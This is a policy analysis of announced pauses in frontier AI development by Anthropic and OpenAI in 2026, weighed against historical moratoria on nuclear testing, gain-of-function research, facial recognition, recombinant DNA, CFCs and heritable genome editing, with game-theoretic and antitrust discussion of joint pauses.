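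Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that pretraining was due to start in November, though METR's evaluators could confirm the original date if they can see the internal schedule. Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause of the delay, but training can also start late because chips arrive late or the research isn't ready. The transfer of staff is stronger evidence of restraint, because moving more than 100 people, some of them senior, away from capability work is expensive and slows that work whatever the reason for the delay.

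The announcement appeared to cost Anthropic little in the stock market. The company had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, and they had fallen below the initial price of $83 the week before the essay. On the morning of November 30 they rose about 8%, to $98.85. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported both the rise and mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. If investors reward companies for looking careful, even a careless company has a reason to announce a delay. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought, and they may simply have expected a short delay to do little harm.

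On the other tests of restraint, the two companies' actions resemble their earlier promises. Each company decides when its own delay ends, faces no penalty for ending it early, and leaves its rivals free to continue. Anthropic has at least allowed an outsider to observe.

The calls for a slowdown probably didn't cause OpenAI's pauses. The company gave incidents and Astra's abilities as its reasons, and the first pause came before Amodei and other chief executives asked for a slower pace. Anthropic's delay is more closely connected to the calls, since Amodei announced it and had also made the best-known call, but he might well have delayed the model even if he hadn't written either essay.

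### The prisoner's dilemma

Companies that want a slower industry say they can't slow it alone. Anthropic argued in June that if it paused by itself, another company would take the lead and nobody would gain the time for public deliberation that a pause is meant to provide. In November Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. Parekh notes that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months.

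The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of this collective action problem. Suppose companies A and B must each choose to slow down or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, in arbitrary units.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1. Both would have preferred to slow down together and get 3 each.

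A penalty can change this. If both companies sign an agreement under which a company that races loses 2 units, racing against a cautious rival brings 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from slowing down. Racing against another racer brings −1, which is less than the 0 from slowing down, so slowing down is now better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect if inspectors caught every breach. If they catch only some, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 1, so a penalty of 2 works only if inspectors catch more than half of breaches, and a milder penalty requires better detection.

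Fast verification can deter cheating even without a penalty, provided that the other company can start racing as soon as it detects the cheating. In a one-year agreement where the benefits in the table build up evenly, a cheat would earn at the rate of 4 until the rival noticed and at the rate of 1 afterwards. If detection takes a fraction *s* of the year, the cheat's total is 4*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 3*s*. That exceeds the 3 from keeping the agreement only if *s* is more than two-thirds, so detection within eight months removes the incentive to cheat. Recursive self-improvement would make the time available for detection much shorter, because a company that secretly gained a few months might then pull too far ahead for others to catch up.

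The dilemma may not fit every company. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A company with the preferences in the table would not slow down then, since it would gain most by racing while the others waited. Anthropic's statement fits a different game, in which racing alone is worth perhaps 2 instead of 4 because an accident could ruin the winner as well. In that game each company prefers to slow down if the other does, and races only for fear of being left behind, so verification would be enough without a fine.

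A company whose preferences haven't changed has every reason to make the same promise to stop if others verifiably stop, because the promise doesn't require it to do anything until someone builds a way to verify that the others have stopped. This is a good reason to build one, as the staff asked in July, since it would show which companies meant what they said.

### Antitrust law and a joint pause

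American companies that agreed to slow down together could be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a joint pause has this form, because competitors would agree not to develop or release products.

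Using the pausing scheme by Alaga and Schuett, he shows that the danger depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | More defensible than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
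| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High, and a court might condemn it automatically |
| A statute orders them to stop at certain thresholds | The problem largely disappears, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Arrangements such as verification, duties to notify rivals and penalties for leaving would solve the prisoner's dilemma, but they are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defense. When an engineers' group told the Supreme Court that the group's ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, the court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

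On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. According to Felstead's analysis, the subscribers' difficulty will be proving that there was an agreement. Several executives can praise the same essay without promising one another anything, and Google's later boast about self-improvement is weak evidence of a secret deal to avoid it. Even if the suit fails, it could make companies more cautious about what they say to each other.

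Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable. A company can pause its own training, cancel a model or hire more safety researchers without asking a competitor, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so. But a waiver matters when companies want to agree on a common limit. Antitrust law helps explain why there was no joint pause, but not why Anthropic chose to wait 14 days instead of 60.

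Other solutions attract more support than a general exemption. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts in November, most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because AI companies could use it to cover for ordinary collusion. He considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei's fifth principle would provide such a statute, under which companies would follow legal thresholds instead of their own agreement.

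### The critics and the companies' replies

Karpf objects to a company appointing the people who check it. He argues that bank supervisors can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, while an evaluator whom Anthropic invites has no such backing. He also sees a problem with pay, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. In his view, evaluators who earn that much from the industry's own funders depend on the people they are checking, and those who earn a fifth of it will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

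The second and third principles in Amodei's second essay would partly address this by making both testing and embedded evaluators compulsory and giving the testers power to block a model. They wouldn't remove the problem of pay, which exists in banking too, and until Congress acts, Anthropic can still ask METR to leave.

Mowshowitz objects to the strategy as a whole. Amodei defends building frontier models by pointing to a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a careful company's practices. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they rejected which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this but thinks Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and drawing others into that race. He considers its safety standard "woefully inadequate", so a competition to match it would not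 make the outcome acceptable. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example without being in the lead, which weakens the argument for staying in the lead.

Häggström goes further and wants Anthropic to stop alone. In a recent debate, he favors "SURA" (Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness), and he believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying this, whatever its competitors do. Amodei replies that a halt is undesirable as well as infeasible, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. They disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. If Häggström is right about that, even a short delay is worth almost any commercial loss, but if Amodei is right, a lone halt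 would give the lead to a less careful company for little benefit.

Other skeptics suspect marketing or regulatory capture, an attempt to shape rules in Anthropic's favor. Amodei acknowledged both accusations in his first essay. The marketing charge is hard to refute while the delays are short and the share price rises. The capture charge is less convincing for the proposed waiting period, which covers only companies at or near the frontier and so would not burden small newcomers. The wait applies when a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, so the leading company would usually have to wait first, while a rival with a weaker model could keep working and catch up.

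## Which announced pauses in other technologies were reversed, and why?

The Soviet Union broke the 1958 nuclear test moratorium after less than three years, and New Orleans and Virginia loosened their bans on police use of facial recognition after less than two. Two pauses on risky virus research, begun in 2012 and 2014, also ended, but mostly because governments had put new safeguards in place. A pause that ends once safeguards exist has done what its supporters wanted, but a pause that collapses can leave a race moving faster than before, as happened with nuclear testing.

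### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout became a worldwide political issue, and the Soviet Union began calling for a test ban. At the end of March 1958 it announced a halt to its own tests. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says this put the United States under great political pressure. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, so it gave up little by halting. It resumed testing that autumn because the United States and Britain had carried on.

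Over the summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 monitoring stations on land and ten ships could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year while diplomats negotiated a treaty.

The 1958 moratorium covered all nuclear weapons tests, including underground ones, but not the design or production of weapons. The United States and Britain stopped testing on October 31, and Time reported that they would hold off for a year, provided that Western monitors detected no Soviet explosions. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, then stopped too. The three governments had made separate promises and signed no agreement, so each could withdraw on its own.

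In August 1959, with the treaty talks stuck, Eisenhower extended the American pause in nuclear testing by two months. Britain did the same, and Moscow promised not to resume until another country did, according to Time. On December 29 Eisenhower let the American promise expire. He declared the country "free to resume nuclear weapons testing", but said it would give notice first. The pause held for another 20 months, even though the nuclear-weapons establishments were "pushing hard" to resume, according to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned*.

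The negotiators never agreed on inspection. Explosions in the atmosphere are easy to detect from other countries, but a small one underground can look like an earthquake. American data from late 1958 suggested that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling the two apart. By 1961 the United States and Britain wanted at least 12 visits a year to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government regarded these visits as spying and would accept only three. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet officials complained that a NATO member was testing during the pause.

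On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Premier Nikita Khrushchev said his government had acted "with an aching heart" because the West was threatening war over Germany, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. The White House replied that Moscow had created the crisis itself and was using it as a pretext, according to a statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev had told Soviet weapons scientists of the decision in July, before the Berlin Wall went up but when the dispute over the city was already serious.

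The United States held an underground test on September 15, 1961, but needed until April 25, 1962, to resume testing in the atmosphere. By then the Soviet Union had completed a series of some 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. According to Time, a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe found that Soviet weapons were catching up with American ones in many respects.

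| Nuclear tests | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

From 1958 to 1962 the United States averaged about 37 nuclear tests a year and the Soviet Union 34, both more than in 1957. The moratorium therefore seems to have shifted tests to the months before and after it more than it prevented them, though both programs were growing and might have tested even more without it. The moratorium also spared people nearly three years of fresh fallout from the two largest programs.

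Kennedy concluded that watching for explosions was not enough, and said he would also demand inspections to catch preparations for tests. Glenn Seaborg, chair of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another uncontrolled moratorium, according to the document list in the U.S. State Department's *October 1961*. Public pressure over fallout from the new tests then forced serious negotiations, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In 1963 the three governments banned all tests except those underground.

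### Research that makes viruses more transmissible

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, often to find out which natural changes would make it more dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. A US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would help others copy the work.

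In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. It covered any research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with the live viruses that could already spread between ferrets, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Other flu research could continue. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that the chair of the advisory board had promoted the idea together with Fouchier and Kawaoka. The pausing scientists could therefore decide when to start again, and nobody was responsible for punishing a laboratory that ignored the pause.

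Researchers extended the pause on H5N1 transmission research, and it lasted a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had met the conditions for safe research and that others nearly had. Forty researchers declared the pause over in January 2013. In their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, they acknowledged that the work carried risks but argued that the benefits were greater, because a virus that spreads between mammals could also emerge in nature. They asked US laboratories and US-funded laboratories abroad to wait until the US government had decided on its conditions. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two new policies the next month.

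A second pause began in October 2014, this time imposed by the US government. That summer, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had mishandled dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, cited such accidents in its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). Critics of gain-of-function research had also been lobbying for a halt. Scientific American quoted the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall calling the plan "a knee-jerk reaction".

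The U.S. government withheld new money from projects that seemed likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also stopped such work under existing contracts but made the pause voluntary for scientists with existing grants, according to a government question-and-answer document. The restriction was to last until officials adopted a new policy.

The 2014 pause shut off funding for 21 studies, Discover reported. The NIH later made exceptions for ten, five on influenza and five on MERS, leaving 11 without funding. In December 2017, after a little more than three years, the agency lifted the pause because the government had created a panel to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. The panel soon approved projects by Fouchier and Kawaoka. Critics complained that it reviewed very few projects and kept its members' names secret.

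The Covid-19 pandemic reopened the argument because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" until they had a stricter policy. NIH (2025) then ended its support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH staff had removed projects from the list that they decided did not meet the definition, but a senior official ordered them to submit the full list.

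The suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and noted that the NIH had flagged another 172 awards of all kinds for possible suspension. It isn't clear how many of those the agency later suspended or exempted. The American Society for Microbiology complained in its *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* that some of the halted experiments had been safe, standard practice for more than 40 years.

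The stricter policy came on July 20, 2026, and replaced the rules of 2017 and 2024. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for seven kinds of research that could have serious consequences for society, including making an organism more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. An independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it to do so would require new legislation.

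Even some people who wanted tighter control were unsure how the policy would turn out. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, said officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities instead of risking a ban on research that could prevent disease.

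The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets deadlines that work out to October 18 for the body and November 17 for the guidance. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, still listed the flagged work as paused. By then the suspension had lasted a year and a half, although Trump's order had given officials about four months to write the policy.

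### Facial recognition

Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Researchers had already found that Rekognition struggled to determine the sex of people with darker skin, a finding Amazon disputed. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021) reports that groups searching for victims of human trafficking kept their access during the moratorium.

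Only Amazon could end its moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software. The company said the moratorium might give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress did not pass them, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", according to The Hill's *Amazon extends facial recognition moratorium for police*. It has not announced an end since. The moratorium restrained Amazon more than it restrained the police, who could buy similar software from other companies, including Clearview AI, which had collected an enormous number of photos from social media.

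In November 2021, Meta said it would shut down the Facebook system that recognized people in users' photos and delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules. It had also agreed to pay $650 million to settle a privacy lawsuit in Illinois, so keeping the system had become expensive. Meta kept the underlying technology and remained free to use it again.

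In October 2024, about three years after shutting down its old facial recognition system, Meta began testing the technology again to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people get back into locked accounts. These uses are much narrower than the old system, and Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison. It left Illinois, Texas, Britain, the European Union and South Korea out of the first tests because it lacked clearance from regulators there, so the law still restricted its use of facial recognition after its voluntary pause had ended.

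According to EPIC (2022), a privacy group, New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, after the police department admitted it had hidden its use of the technology from the city council for years. The ban also covered several other surveillance tools, including devices that imitate cellphone towers. The council passed the ban 6 to 1 and could change it by another ordinary vote.

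New Orleans reversed its ban on police use of facial recognition after 19 months. Homicide reports in the city over the previous two years had risen 67% compared with the two years before, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), and the police superintendent said officers needed the technology to solve the killings. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to allow it again. Police could now use it, with a judge's approval, to investigate 39 types of violent crime (Insurance Journal, *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops*, 2022). Mayor LaToya Cantrell welcomed the change as a step towards public safety, while the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana said there was "absolutely no evidence" that it would reduce violence, Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

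The 2022 ordinance allowed searches only in specific cases of violent crime, but police did not keep to these limits either. EPIC's *Project Dystopia* describes how a private network with more than 200 facial recognition cameras sent officers live alerts when it detected people on a list. Murders fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024, but the council did not restore the ban.

From July 2021 to July 2022, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the state legislature authorized it. The restriction followed the discovery that police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach had used Clearview AI without the knowledge of city leaders, according to CPO Magazine. In 2022 the legislature passed a law allowing police to use facial recognition in certain situations, such as identifying a suspect, a witness or a body. A federal agency must first have found that the software's error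 rate is no more than 2% for any demographic group.

The change in Virginia came after homicides rose by almost 30% across the country in 2020. Six lobbyists hired by Clearview AI partly drove the new law, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. Legislators worried about crime might have acted without the lobbying, but Clearview had an interest in the result because it wanted police customers.

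### Planned endings and reversals

A pause has a planned ending only if the people who announced it said what had to happen before it ended, and that then happened. The 2014 funding pause is the clearest example, because officials promised to keep it until they had a new policy, and they kept that promise. This doesn't prove that the new policy was good enough.

| Pause | How long it held | How it ended |
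|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Just under 3 years | Reversal |
| Bird flu research, 2012 | 1 year | Mostly as planned |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Just over 3 years | As planned |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | At least 18 months | Still in force in mid-November 2026 |
| Amazon, 2020 | Extended indefinitely in 2021 | No end announced |
| Facebook, 2021 | About 3 years | Partial reversal |
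| New Orleans, 2020 | 19 months | Partial reversal |
| Virginia, 2021 | 1 year | Partial reversal, with an accuracy standard |

The bird flu pause fits less well because the researchers themselves judged that laboratories were ready. OpenAI's second training pause in 2026 has the same weakness, since the company judged its own safeguards.

Only the nuclear moratorium ended because a rival defected, and even then the Soviet Union waited 18 months after the first test by France, a smaller rival, before it resumed testing. Preparation was the bigger problem. Quick detection deters cheating only if the other side can respond quickly. Soviet tests were impossible to hide, but the United States still needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. An AI developer could gain a similar head start by spending a joint pause assembling chips, data and plans for its next model, and inspectors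 who looked only for training runs would miss these preparations.

When a pause reached its end date with no rule to replace it, the outcome was less predictable. The nuclear pause lasted 20 months after Eisenhower's promise expired, and Amazon extended its moratorium when Congress failed to act. But California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired in January 2023 after an attempt to make it permanent failed. When a law lapses, the activity becomes legal again unless legislators act, whereas Amazon would have had to decide to start selling to the police and would have been criticized for it.

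Political changes can loosen restrictions or tighten them. The rise in murders turned a 6-to-1 majority in New Orleans into a 4-to-2 majority the other way, while a new president made the limits on virus research stricter than ever. In both cases the people in power could act largely on their own. Crime also stopped new bans from passing. According to Dave (2022), officials in West Lafayette, Indiana, twice failed to enact one within six months, citing the technology's value in investigations.

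Commercial demand explains the facial recognition cases better than the others. Amazon could give up police customers without losing much revenue because Rekognition was a small part of its business. Selling to the police was Clearview AI's main business, and the company paid lobbyists to defend that business. Frontier AI developers are closer to Clearview's position because a long pause would hold back the products that most of their revenue depends on.

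## Which limits on technology lasted, and what did they have in common?

Some limits on technology have held for decades. The main nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere, industry gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and American biologists still work under rules that grew out of a pause in 1974. A newer limit, on gene-edited babies, seems to have held since a Chinese scientist broke it in 2018. In all four cases, people could still get much of what they wanted in other ways, which may be harder with frontier AI.

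### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with a virus that can cause tumors when a colleague warned him that its genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he put off the next experiments. By late 1973 other researchers had inserted frog DNA into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria copied it.

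In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg and Singer wrote the same in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), though they had helped organize the conference that the letter called for. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975, seven months after the pause began, and most agreed that the research should go ahead under strict rules, which ended the pause.

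The NIH issued its rules in July 1976. Each type of experiment required a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at P1 to airlocks and showers at P4, and a level of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle biological level, EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory, so a spill of a billion would leave about ten alive. *Trust in Science* explains that containment mattered so much because nobody could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them.

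Universities had to approve experiments in advance, and the NIH, which paid for most of the research, could cut off a scientist's funding. In 1980 a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used recombinant genes on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. The NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants and put conditions on the others. He objected that UCLA's committee had been slow and lacked expertise, but the government's Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). The NIH can still suspend or end a grant for breaking the rules, according to its *research involving recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules*.

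Some breaches had smaller consequences. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a San Francisco laboratory that used a plasmid in early 1977 before the NIH had certified it. After discovering the mistake, the scientists kept studying the resulting clones and only later destroyed them. The rules did not cover private companies, although Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that companies complied voluntarily. Genentech, an early biotechnology company, found a legal way around the rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so Genentech beat its rivals by building an artificial copy of the gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

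The NIH began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA experiments in late 1978 and had published five amendments by the end of 1980. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer attributed this to the evidence that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* gives more weight to universities and companies that wanted to profit from cloning. Both explanations can be true, because officials will find it easier to act on reassuring evidence when a new industry is asking them to.

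*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues for regulating AI, cites Asilomar as evidence that strict controls need not hold back scientific progress. That seems right, but the case doesn't show that the controls prevented a disaster. Berg and Singer themselves concluded that the scientists who had seen no risk in 1975 were correct. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, James Watson, who signed the letter calling for the pause, later regretted supporting it and campaigned against legislation.

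### Nuclear testing

The 1963 test-ban treaty lasted, unlike the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, partly because it banned less. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to explode nuclear devices in the atmosphere, under water or in space. The treaty still allowed underground tests, for which they had never agreed on inspections. Each government could detect atmospheric tests with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It has no formal penalty, but if one country had broken it, the others would have been free to resume the banned tests.

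*30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international group of doctors who oppose nuclear weapons, points out that the three governments gave up tests that spread fallout but kept testing underground to develop new weapons. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The treaty was real restraint as a health measure, but close to a token gesture as a way to slow the arms race. France and China never signed and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, but the original three still kept to the treaty.

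The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month pause and a ban starting in late 1996, which would end if another country tested after it took effect. India did so in 1998, so the moratorium now depends mostly on each president's policy. American laboratories check their weapons with computer simulations and with experiments too small to set off a self-sustaining chain reaction. This works well for a country with data from more than a thousand past tests.

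The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to make the halt permanent. It bars both civilian and military nuclear explosions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But it can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A worldwide network of instruments already monitors for explosions, but inspectors can't demand to visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century.

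In late October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War, his new name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Energy Department does the testing, and that later statements by senior officials didn't settle whether he meant explosions. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. At the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief was still warning governments not to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

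Small underground explosions are still hard to detect. If a bomb goes off in a large cavity, the surrounding rock shakes less, an effect known as decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to help detect the kind of secret test that China has allegedly conducted.

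The moratorium on nuclear testing has survived without a treaty in force partly because it serves US interests. Specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) say that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, giving them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set a schedule for cutting CFCs. They soon made the schedule much stricter.

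| Year of agreement | Limit on the main CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels, then cut by half by the late 1990s |
| 1990 | End production by 2000 |
| 1992 | End production by 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs. A fund financed by richer countries paid the extra cost of switching, and it has received more than $4 billion since 1991. Members could also speed up the schedule by a two-thirds vote that bound every member, without ratifying a new treaty.

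The Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop selling to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, whoever races ahead while the others wait takes the market. Under the protocol, a country that refused to join would lose access to much of the market, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. Eventually every country joined.

CFC producers gave up a profitable chemical, but they could keep selling coolants. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, was developing substitutes and could expect to charge more for them. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to put the most advanced AI research under one international body, cites this switch to "safer HFC technology" as a precedent. HFCs spare the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016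 governments agreed to cut them too.

Governments report their own production and trade figures, which scientists can check against measurements of the air. In 2018 a team led by the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Members can suspend the trade rights of a country that breaks the rules, but they have usually offered it help on condition that it complies.

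### Heritable genome editing

The organizers of Asilomar deliberately left human genetic engineering off the agenda. It remained a mostly theoretical problem until 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way to edit genes. Editing an embryo also changes the genes that the child will later pass on, so scientists call it heritable editing.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. His team had forged an ethics certificate, recruited eight couples and edited embryos to make the children immune to HIV. Two women gave birth to three babies. A court convicted He and two colleagues of illegal medical practice because none of them was qualified to work as a doctor. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). His colleagues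 also received prison sentences, one of them suspended. China has since made it a specific crime to implant a gene-edited embryo.

A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, a few of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. The United States limits it less directly. Since 2015 Congress has attached a rider, an extra clause, to the annual budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would use embryos edited this way. Nobody may run a trial without applying to the FDA, so the rider works as a ban. The FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports that the House's budget bill for 2027 includes the rider again. But if Congress leaves it out one year, the FDA could start accepting applications.

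Compliance is hard to check. No inspector looks for edited embryos in fertility clinics, and He Jiankui got past ethics review with a forged certificate. The authorities began investigating after he publicly claimed success, so a scientist who kept quiet might have escaped notice. The lack of known births from edited embryos since then is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than a lack of nuclear explosions would be.

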